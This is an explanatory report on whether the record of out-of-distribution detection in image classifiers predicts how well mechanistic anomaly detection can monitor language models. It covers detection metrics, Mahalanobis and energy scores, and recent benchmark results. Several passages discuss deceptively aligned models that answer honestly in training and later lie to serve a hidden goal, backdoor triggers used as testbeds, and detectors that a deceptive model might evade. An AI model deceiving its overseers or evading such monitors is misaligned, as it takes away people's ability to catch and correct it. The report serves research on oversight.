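# Does the record of out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers carry over to detecting unfamiliar computation in language models?

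## What is the difference between an unfamiliar input and unfamiliar computation?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Researchers have worked on it for about a decade, mostly with image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a newer idea from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It means flagging outputs that a model produced through internal computation unlike the computation it uses on trusted examples, even when the input and output both look ordinary. It is an open question how well the mixed results of OOD detection predict MAD's success with language models.

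Detecting unfamiliar computation matters because most safeguards require somebody to anticipate the failure. A filter that screens a chatbot's replies for instructions on making weapons works because its developers gathered examples of such instructions. A novelty detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, so it might catch a failure that nobody has foreseen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) among the possible ways to monitor AI systems, because a model acting for abnormal reasons may be a sign of trouble even when nobody can describe those reasons. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes methods designed specifically for MAD as rare. The most closely related field with a track record is out-of-distribution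 (OOD) detection.

### Scores, thresholds and two yardsticks

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, put the OOD question in roughly its present form, asking whether one can predict if a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They worried that classifiers fail silently. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it classified the noise as a digit with about 91% confidence. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie rather than label it as a dish.

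What counts as a different source is partly a matter of choice. Yang and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the categories the model was trained on, from covariate shift, where the category is familiar but the style or setting is new. The selfie is a semantic shift. A watercolour of a pizza, shown to a classifier trained only on photographs, is a covariate shift, and most researchers in the field would want the classifier to accept it and label it "pizza". Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, one may prefer a model that rejects anything even slightly unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey on data such as transaction networks and molecules, illustrates the same point with a table in which the same item is familiar under one definition of the target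 and unfamiliar under another.

Once someone has made that choice, a detector gives each case an anomaly score and flags the cases beyond a chosen threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's confidence in its top category, treating inputs with lower confidence as more suspicious. A stricter threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, so researchers wanted a way to compare detectors that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

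The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal case. Suppose four normal cases score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two anomalies score 4 and 6. The anomaly scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, all except 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

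The other measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs (*In or Out?*, 2023). With 1,000 normal pictures and 200 unfamiliar ones, the detector accepts 950 of the normal pictures. If it also accepts 60 of the unfamiliar ones, FPR@95 is 30%. Lower is better. The name, short for "false positive rate", is confusing because "positive" here means "normal", so a false positive is an anomaly the detector missed. This usage dates back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), but *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to papers that cite one another yet compute the figure in two different ways. The second way is to take the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

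A detector can score well on either measure and still be useless in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs flags the other 5%, so if one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, a detector that catches it also raises about 500 false alarms.

### Distance in units of variation

Many detectors use activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the average for normal data, relative to how much the normal activations vary in each direction.

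Suppose two activations are uncorrelated and average zero over the normal data, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Their standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations out in the first direction, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(4²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 2. The point (2, 2) is one standard deviation out in the first direction and four in the second, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(2²/4 + 2²/0.25) = √17, or about 4.12. The point (2, 2) is more unusual, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is smaller (2.83 against 4), because normal data is rarely as far as 2 from the mean in the second direction.

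With more activations, and correlations between them, the formula is d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the standard recipe for image classifiers. It takes the activations just before the layer that produces the category scores, computes a mean for each category and a single covariance matrix for all of them, and scores a new picture by its distance to the nearest mean. (The paper omits the square root, so the two points above would score 4 and 17, in the same order.) The recipe assumes that each category forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape for every category. Müller and Hein found that the activations of some strong classifiers fit this assumption badly, and that detection suffers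 when they do.

### Novelty in what the model does

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described a different target for detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Christiano defines a function f that combines an AI model with some numerical property of its output. On a training set D, the value of f varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the aim is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] is due to the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much is due to new ones.

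An invented model that adds two whole numbers illustrates this. It uses column addition with carries, unless either number ends in 37, in which case it takes the answer from a separate lookup table. Let f be the total the model returns. Let D be a collection of sums written in ordinary digits, none involving a number that ends in 37, with an average total of 1,000.

The model returns 1,648 for 1,236 + 412. Column addition accounts for all of this answer's deviation of 648 from the mean, just as it accounts for the differences between sums in D. The model also answers 1,237 + 412 correctly, returning 1,649, and the deviation of 649 is unremarkable, but column addition accounts for none of it.

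D is a trusted set, meaning examples on which we assume that the model's behaviour and the reasons for it are normal. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the practical task in these terms: the person building the detector has the model and some trusted inputs, and must sort untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous without any labelled examples of them. Whether an input counts as anomalous always depends on the trusted set. If D had contained many sums with 37, the lookup would have been one of the normal reasons, and a detector would have been right not to flag it.

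The scheme can still work if D contains a few stray cases, and ARC outlines a conservative rule for handling them. Suppose we could list the reasons for the model's behaviour on D and the share of the behaviour that each explains, and were confident that the bad reasons together explain less than some small share ε. Then any group of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might be the full set of good ones. For each new input, we look for the group meeting this threshold that explains the least of the output, and flag the input if that group leaves the output unexplained.

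Say ε is 1%, and the lookup produces 0.5% of the totals in D. Column addition alone covers the other 99.5%, so it qualifies, and since it doesn't explain 1,237 + 412, the rule flags that sum. The rule also raises false alarms on rare but harmless routes. If sums with a carry in every column made up 0.3% of D and counted as a separate reason, that reason could be left out too, and the rule would flag all of those sums. ARC thinks it can tolerate such false alarms. It is more concerned about a model that handles a new situation in a new and perfectly good way, such as an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and stops a thief by a means absent from its training. A detector may flag this as readily as it would flag a trick.

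### The four combinations

Christiano distinguishes ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that are themselves outliers, perhaps because a different process produced them, from MAD, which looks for outliers in how f handles the input. A model may handle an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally, and the adding model does both. Roman numerals are outliers because they never occur in D, but the model converts them to ordinary digits and then adds in columns as usual.

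| | Familiar computation | Unfamiliar computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | 1,236 + 412: column addition. Neither detector should flag it. | 1,237 + 412: lookup table. Only a MAD detector should flag it. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | MCCXXXVI + CDXII: conversion, then column addition. Only an OOD detector should flag it. | MCCXXXVII + CDXII: conversion, then lookup table. Both should flag it. |

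The case for MAD rests mostly on the top right cell. The input there doesn't reveal the unfamiliar computation, and neither does the output as long as the entry in the lookup table is correct. If the entry were wrong, the model would still pass any test that included no number ending in 37.

ARC's main worry of this kind is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers did not intend. The model answers accurately during training because accuracy serves that goal, and gives deliberately false answers later, when they serve it better. ARC hopes that different mechanisms produce the answers in the two periods, even if the same parts of the network are active in both. This is a conjecture, and nobody has such a model to test it on.

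Researchers therefore test detectors on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If an attacker had installed the lookup table, 37 would be the trigger. Keenan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that may answer "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained the model to respond to. Whoever plants the backdoor knows which answers are anomalous, so they can easily check whether a detector is right. MAD is broader than backdoor detection. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that people who look for backdoors typically assume a rare codeword or pattern in the input, whereas MAD requires no assumption about how the abnormal behaviour arises.

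### Where the distinction blurs

The table is tidier than a real network would be, because converting Roman numerals is itself a computation that the model never performs on D. The bottom left cell holds familiar computation if we consider only the step that yields the total, but not if we consider the whole path from input to output, and Christiano's formulation leaves open which to use. Jenner concedes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that current tools for taking a network apart identify which internal features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are.

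Keenan and colleagues try to do without such a definition. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers it learned in training, and record how the model's loss, a measure of error, changes on the trusted examples and on the new case. If the same computation produces the answers to both, the losses should rise and fall together. For example, changing the weights used for column addition should shift the loss on 1,236 + 412 along with the loss on the trusted sums, but not the loss on 1,237 + 412. The loss on the Roman numerals would presumably follow the loss on the trusted sums only in part, since both involve addition but only the Roman numerals need conversion.

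Work on OOD detection has also blurred the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar computation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many popular detectors measure whether an input leads to unusual activations or unconfident predictions, which sometimes gives a different answer from whether the input comes from a different source. The Mahalanobis detector is one of these, and Johnston and colleagues used a close variant of it for MAD. They computed the mean and covariance of a language model's activations on a trusted set, scored new prompts by their distance from that mean, and reported the AUROC. On the adding model, such a detector would probably flag the Roman numerals, because different symbols produce different activations, at least in the early layers. It would catch the lookup only if the lookup changed the activations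 it measures by enough.

The two fields use many of the same methods, so the image record is evidence about MAD, but three differences limit how strong that evidence is. First, OOD detection looks for novelty in the input, while MAD looks for it in the processing. Second, most image benchmarks don't include anyone trying to evade the detector, whereas an attacker or a deceptive model might try to evade a MAD detector. Third, researchers can easily test an OOD detector on images of something else, but they have no labelled collection of the unforeseen failures that MAD is meant to catch.

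## What does the image-classifier record show?

Detectors for image classifiers have become good at flagging images that are very different from the training data, but they still miss many images from new categories that resemble the training categories. Researchers call the first kind far out-of-distribution (far OOD), such as a handwritten digit shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They call the second kind near OOD, such as a breed of dog for which the classifier has no category. Some misses come from weak classifiers or faulty test sets. Others come from what the detectors measure, and these are most clearly relevant to other uses of novelty detection.

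### Scores from confidence, energy and distance

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each category and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit for category c, the softmax function gives that category the probability p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline uses the largest of these probabilities.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the baseline doesn't reflect how large the logits are overall. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives picture A logits of 9, 5 and 5, and picture B logits of 4, 0 and 0. The top probability is 96.5% for both. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k). It is −9.04 for A and −4.04 for B. Higher energy counts as more anomalous, so B counts as more anomalous than A. The method is based on the assumption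 that a classifier tends to produce larger logits for the kinds of picture it learned from.

Distance-based scores use the activations just before the logits, which papers on OOD detection call features. Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis version in 2018. A nearest-neighbour version from 2022 measures the distance between a new picture's features and those of the most similar training pictures, without assuming how each category's features are distributed. Several newer methods adjust the features and then compute an energy score. For instance, ReAct clips unusually high activations, and ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest.

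Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The developer collects a set of foreign pictures and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. The training loss is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

where ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, y is the correct label, x′ is a foreign picture, α sets how much the foreign pictures count, and u is the uniform distribution. With ten categories, the classifier pays a penalty unless it gives each of them a probability of 10% on every foreign picture. The hope is that it will also be unsure about foreign pictures it has never seen.

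Recent papers mostly report results on OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark that fixes which datasets are used and which count as near-OOD or far-OOD. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks, the near-OOD pictures come from two collections of other everyday objects and animals. The far-OOD pictures show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. OpenOOD has similar splits for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories.

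### Near and far results in 2026

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, and scored pictures by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the categories. On a 200-category version of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.835 for near OOD and 0.912 for far OOD. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.882 and 0.910.

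Far-OOD pictures are not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure gave 0.809 for near OOD and 0.805 for far OOD. *AOE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the softmax baseline, which accepted 54.8% of near-OOD pictures and 58.7% of far-OOD pictures at the usual 95% threshold. But on CIFAR-10, it accepted 48.2% of near-OOD pictures and 31.7% of far-OOD pictures. "Near" and "far" describe how similar two datasets look to a person, and the distances between datasets in a network's features need not follow the same order.

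The hardest recent test set comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,597 ImageNet pictures that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 categories. Two annotators examined every picture, and a third joined when they disagreed. The test set contains 655 pictures that they confidently identified as something outside the 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

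They then ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table gives FPR@95, the share of foreign pictures accepted as normal, for four of the classifiers. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 and EVA02-L were also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion weights and learned its features from unlabelled pictures. *In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a near-OOD set of pictures checked by hand. ImageNet-OOD contains ImageNet-21k pictures that fall outside the 1,000 categories.

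| Classifier | Plants (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | NINCO (near) | ImageNet-OOD (near) | Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 44.9% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 1.2% | 5.8% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1.4% | 8.6% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

These figures overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because each cell shows whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that test set, and somebody deploying a detector would have to choose one in advance. On the other hand, Fi-ImageNet-1k is an unusually severe test, because human labellers had mistaken its pictures for members of the training categories.

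Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove the gap between near and far cases either. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions from the internet. With ImageNet as the normal data, the detector accepted 18.2% of texture pictures as normal, but 60.9% of NINCO pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it accepted almost no handwritten digits, but 37.3% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

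### Do newer methods beat the softmax baseline?

Other detection scores often beat the softmax baseline, but not reliably. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results for ResNet-50 averaged over three far-OOD sets. The softmax baseline accepted 51.5% of the out-of-distribution images, and the energy score accepted 38.4%. The Mahalanobis score did worse than the baseline, at 62.9%, but relative Mahalanobis did better, at 40.9%. This variant takes the Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the image's distance to the average of all the training data, so that directions in which all images vary count for less.

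On harder images, the ranking of detectors depends on the classifier. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on their own image set, the energy score did slightly worse than the softmax baseline on ResNet-50 (88.9% against 85.8%, where lower is better) and clearly better on DINOv3-7B (70.8% against 80.2%). The best of the 21 detectors beat the baseline by 5 to 16 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

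*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this dependence on the classifier more systematically, running 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The softmax baseline ranked low on average. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank, but that was only 5.15 out of 21, so other detectors frequently beat it. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all performed at or near their best on the version trained with the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods are over-specialised. The results on Fi-ImageNet-1k fit that suspicion. On SwinV2-B, a network with a different design, SCALE accepted 93.7% of the foreign pictures, while the softmax baseline accepted 78.0%.

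A statistical breakdown of the 56 networks' results supports the same conclusion. The type of foreign data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network accounted for another 21%, far more than the detector or the network alone. AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the original recipe's 76%, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further.

No method wins consistently in other comparisons either. In *RankOOD* (2025), G-ODIN leads one comparison on CIFAR-100 but has the worst near-OOD results on every dataset. Genç and colleagues compared the standard training objective with three alternatives. Each alternative scored higher on some tests, but the standard objective with a simple confidence score gave the most consistent results overall. A developer who knew what kind of unfamiliar image to expect could pick a good detector for it, but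 novelty detection is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Why distance between features misses foreign pictures

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues at New York University and the bank Capital One, argues that the approach itself is at fault. A classifier is trained to separate its own categories from one another, not from everything else, so its features and confidence may not contain the information a detector needs.

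Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it classified about 95% of test pictures correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from pictures of the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats.

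Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features of networks trained on ImageNet contain for telling normal inputs from foreign ones. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both normal and foreign features, then tested it on new examples. Real detectors have no such labels, so the oracle should do better than any of them, but it still made errors on the harder test sets. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But it is a reasonable estimate of how much information the features lack.

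Ordinary detectors fell well short of the oracle, and much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features. For example, suppose a network's features vary independently in d directions, each with a bell-shaped distribution. In units of standard deviation, each direction adds 1 on average to a normal picture's squared Mahalanobis distance, so the total averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A foreign picture shifted by four standard deviations in a single direction adds 4² = 16 to its total. With 32 directions, normal totals average 32 and have a standard deviation of 8, so the foreign picture stands out by two standard deviations. With 512 directions, the extra 480 add only noise, which raises the standard deviation to 32, so the same picture stands out by only half a standard deviation.

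Li and colleagues tested how much removing such directions would help. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to normal and foreign features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best for the Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, a newer type of network that includes ViT-B/16, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

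However, the right directions depend on the kind of unfamiliar image to be detected. The best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on textures and the pictures of plants. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, a method that combines features with logits, are meant to estimate the useful directions from normal data alone. On the vision transformers, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score and sometimes did worse.

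### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on confidence have a different problem, because a classifier's probabilities indicate which of its categories best fits a picture, assuming that one does. Confidence can therefore be low for a normal picture that is ambiguous and high for a foreign picture that strongly resembles one category.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup. These photographs are in-distribution, but the classifier is unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD by confidence, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. ImageNet classifiers were so confident about pictures of striped textures that every confidence-based score did about as well as guessing. A small network trained on cars and trucks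 was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, the softmax baseline accepted 66.5% of foreign pictures at the 95% threshold. The maximum logit, the entropy of the probabilities and the energy score all accepted more than 60%. These averages stayed high even though OpenOOD classes only one of the datasets as near-OOD and the other two as far-OOD, which is easier to detect. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96% of the time on its own kind of data, but when they gave it sentence pairs drawn from image captions, confidence-based scores accepted at least 95% of them as normal.

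Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped on textures, where the two scores had different errors, but gave no consistent advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. When the features of foreign and normal inputs overlap, their logits overlap too, because the network computes the logits from the features.

Some researchers have hoped that ensembles and Bayesian methods would do better. These methods separate the ambiguity in a picture from uncertainty about the model's weights, called epistemic uncertainty, and use the latter as the anomaly score. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulates. With unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, no uncertainty about the weights would remain, but pictures of anything else would still be anomalous. In a small experiment with these three categories, detection got worse as they added training data.

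### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure gives the classifier some of the information it otherwise lacks. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using other objects as the outliers. Detection improved for most sets of foreign categories but not for handwritten digits, probably because the digits look nothing like the outliers the network had seen.

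But outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a wide range of unusual pictures, also made the classifier less accurate on pictures it should have accepted. Li and colleagues tested both networks on familiar categories in a new style or setting, including CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, blur or noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these by more than 10%.

Adding a category for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Both techniques work to the extent that the training outliers resemble the unfamiliar pictures the network is later given.

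### Why likelihood is not the answer either

In 2018, several research groups found that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to foreign pictures than to normal ones. One would expect the opposite, and generative models seem better suited to the task than classifiers, because they learn the distribution of the normal data, p(x), instead of separating categories.

Part of the explanation is that normalising flows, an early type of generative model, mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and those relations are similar in many kinds of picture. Li and colleagues found a comparable problem in a diffusion model, a more recent type that generates pictures by removing noise. They added noise to pictures of textures and had a model trained on ImageNet reconstruct them. It often did so accurately, despite never having trained on textures. Because the error in removing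 noise approximately measures likelihood, many textures looked normal. The same model did reasonably well at flagging plants as unfamiliar.

Another part of the explanation is geometric. In a bell-shaped distribution over 10,000 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, the most likely point is the origin. But samples almost never fall near it, because small deviations in 10,000 directions add up, and a sample's distance from the origin is nearly always close to √10,000 = 100. A perfectly average picture can therefore have a higher likelihood than any real one. Some researchers have responded by testing whether a picture is typical, meaning that some summary of it has a value common among normal data. The result depends on which summary they use. The origin is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates.

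Even a flawless model of the normal data would not be enough, because p(x) is not the probability that x is foreign. Let q(x) be the distribution of foreign data and π the share of inputs that are foreign. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

For a given π, the probability that x is foreign depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x), and p(x) alone doesn't determine that ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data that has a mean of 0 and foreign data that has a mean of 2, both bell-shaped with variance 1. The points 2 and −2 have the same likelihood under the normal data, so a detector that uses only p(x) must treat them alike. But if half of all inputs are foreign, the probability of being foreign is 88% for the point 2 and about 0.2% for −2.

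In this example, a worse model makes a better detector. Ranking points by the true p(x) gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean lies far to the left of all the data, gives higher likelihood to points further left. That happens to be the ideal ranking for this kind of foreign data, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with real features. They used the Mahalanobis score, which amounts to a generative model of a network's features. As they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that ignores how the features vary, the model fitted the normal data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

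Likelihood also depends on details unrelated to whether an input is foreign. Suppose a collection contains equally many dogs and cats, but the dogs come in 1,000 equally common breeds and the cats in 10. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat. These ratings would help find rare breeds, but not animals that are neither dogs nor cats. Recording the same pictures in a different format, such as a logarithmic brightness scale, also changes the likelihoods. It does not change the ratio q(x)/p(x), because it multiplies q(x) and p(x) by the same factor.

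Zhang and Wischik are more hopeful in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, arguing that likelihood ratios are a principled method of OOD detection and not just a patch for flawed models. This agrees with the formula above. But someone has to choose the ratio's second distribution, which represents the foreign data.

### What better classifiers and cleaner tests repair

Some of the poor results were due to faulty test sets. *In or Out?* found many pictures of objects from ImageNet's 1,000 categories in samples from 11 popular test sets that were supposed to exclude them. A detector that correctly accepted such a picture was marked wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full sets with the cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best detector for each. The average share of pictures accepted as normal fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples.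 For a set of animal and plant species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

Weak classifiers also account for some of the failures. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that, on average across 14 test sets other than their own, the best detectors accepted 57.1% of out-of-distribution pictures with the weaker classifier, ResNet-50, and 21.2% with the stronger one, EVA02-L. A network trained on a wide variety of pictures probably has features that separate cats from dogs, even if its final task is only to recognise cats.

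Some of this gain may come from training on categories that were meant to be unfamiliar. EVA02-L was trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. DINOv3-7B, which learned its features without labels, nearly matches EVA02-L on NINCO (18.1% against 16.9%) but accepts about twice as many of the ImageNet-OOD pictures (38.4% against 18.8%). Li and colleagues noticed a similar jump on ImageNet-OOD among networks whose training included ImageNet-21k.

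Scale also helped, though slowly, in their tests of 12 networks of increasing size and pretraining. Even for the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was just under 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This result can also be read as encouraging, because features that allow such a high AUROC on a near-OOD set contain most of what a detector needs.

Even a weak detector can be useful if a person reviews what it flags. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pictures are foreign, and the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal pictures. A detector that accepts 65% of the foreign pictures would flag the other 35, along with 495 normal ones. Checking 530 pictures at random would find about five foreign ones. At EVA02-L's detection rate on NINCO, the reviewer would find 83. This kind of review would be a reasonable way to find mislabelled photographs, where a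 miss does little harm, but a poor way to stop a single dangerous input.

Even with cleaner tests and larger networks, detectors still fail to extract some of the useful information in the features. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the best existing method stayed well below the oracle as the networks grew, and choosing the right features for each foreign dataset closed much of the gap.

Rozumnyi and colleagues isolated the same problem in a different kind of model. SigLIP2-g is a large model that, like CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Given only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, it accepted 71.8% of the pictures in the Fi-ImageNet-1k test set as normal. The researchers then added a list of foreign names and flagged any picture that matched those better than the ImageNet names. The share accepted fell to 51.3% with almost 20,000 names of similar things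 suggested by a language model, and to 6.0% with the names of the 522 kinds of thing actually in the test set.

The model and the pictures were the same each time, and annotators had checked every picture, so neither a weak model nor a faulty test set explains the difference. The model could already tell the foreign pictures apart, but the detector had no description of what to look for. It failed because its objective was to flag anything different, without specifying which differences matter. Any novelty detector that works from normal examples alone could fail this way, whereas only detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence confuse an uncertain label with a foreign picture.

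## Does it help to look at how the model handles an input?

Looking at how a model handles an input removes one of the main problems in the image record, because the detector no longer depends on information the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues' small network had almost the same features for dogs as for cats, because its task didn't depend on the difference. A MAD detector wouldn't need to separate the two if the network processed them identically, since there would be no unfamiliar computation to flag. If the network did something different because the animal was a dog, some of its activations would have to depend on that fact.

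### Why a difference in behaviour leaves a trace

If two inputs produce different outputs, their activations must differ at every layer through which the whole computation passes. Let h(x) be all the activations at such a layer, and let g be the rest of the computation, so that the output is f(x) = g(h(x)). If h(x₁) = h(x₂), then g produces the same output for both inputs, so f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂) implies h(x₁) ≠ h(x₂). An image detector has no such guarantee, because a classifier may give a dog and a cat the same label, and then nothing requires their activations to differ.

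MAD should also catch cases where the output looks the same as usual, but the guarantee doesn't directly cover them. In ARC's main example of such a case, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault, or that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay.

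ARC starts from a collection of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The model's predictions there follow a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond keeps its shape and position over time. The model's weights and the situations in the collection should together explain this pattern, and that explanation is called the normal reason. For a model that simulates physics, the normal reason might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the last. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, the detector checks whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction.

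Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The frames still match, but only because the thief made the fake to look like the original. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would not make the frames match for the normal reason. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if a thief somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly say the thief had not stolen it.

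The logical guarantee applies to this example indirectly. If a thief has taken the diamond and fixed a photograph of it in front of the camera, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond. Without the photograph, it would predict an empty vault, so its activations must depend on the photograph. But the photograph and a real diamond lead to the same output, so the difference between their activations may disappear at some layer. A detector has to use activations from before that layer.

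Christiano applies the same reasoning to deceptive alignment. He imagines a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. In training, the model always chooses to be honest, and its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos. Later, when it lies to help a robot rebellion, its answers vary with what is strategically useful. If a detector caught this change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people could not judge the flagged case.

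### Can a detector find the difference?

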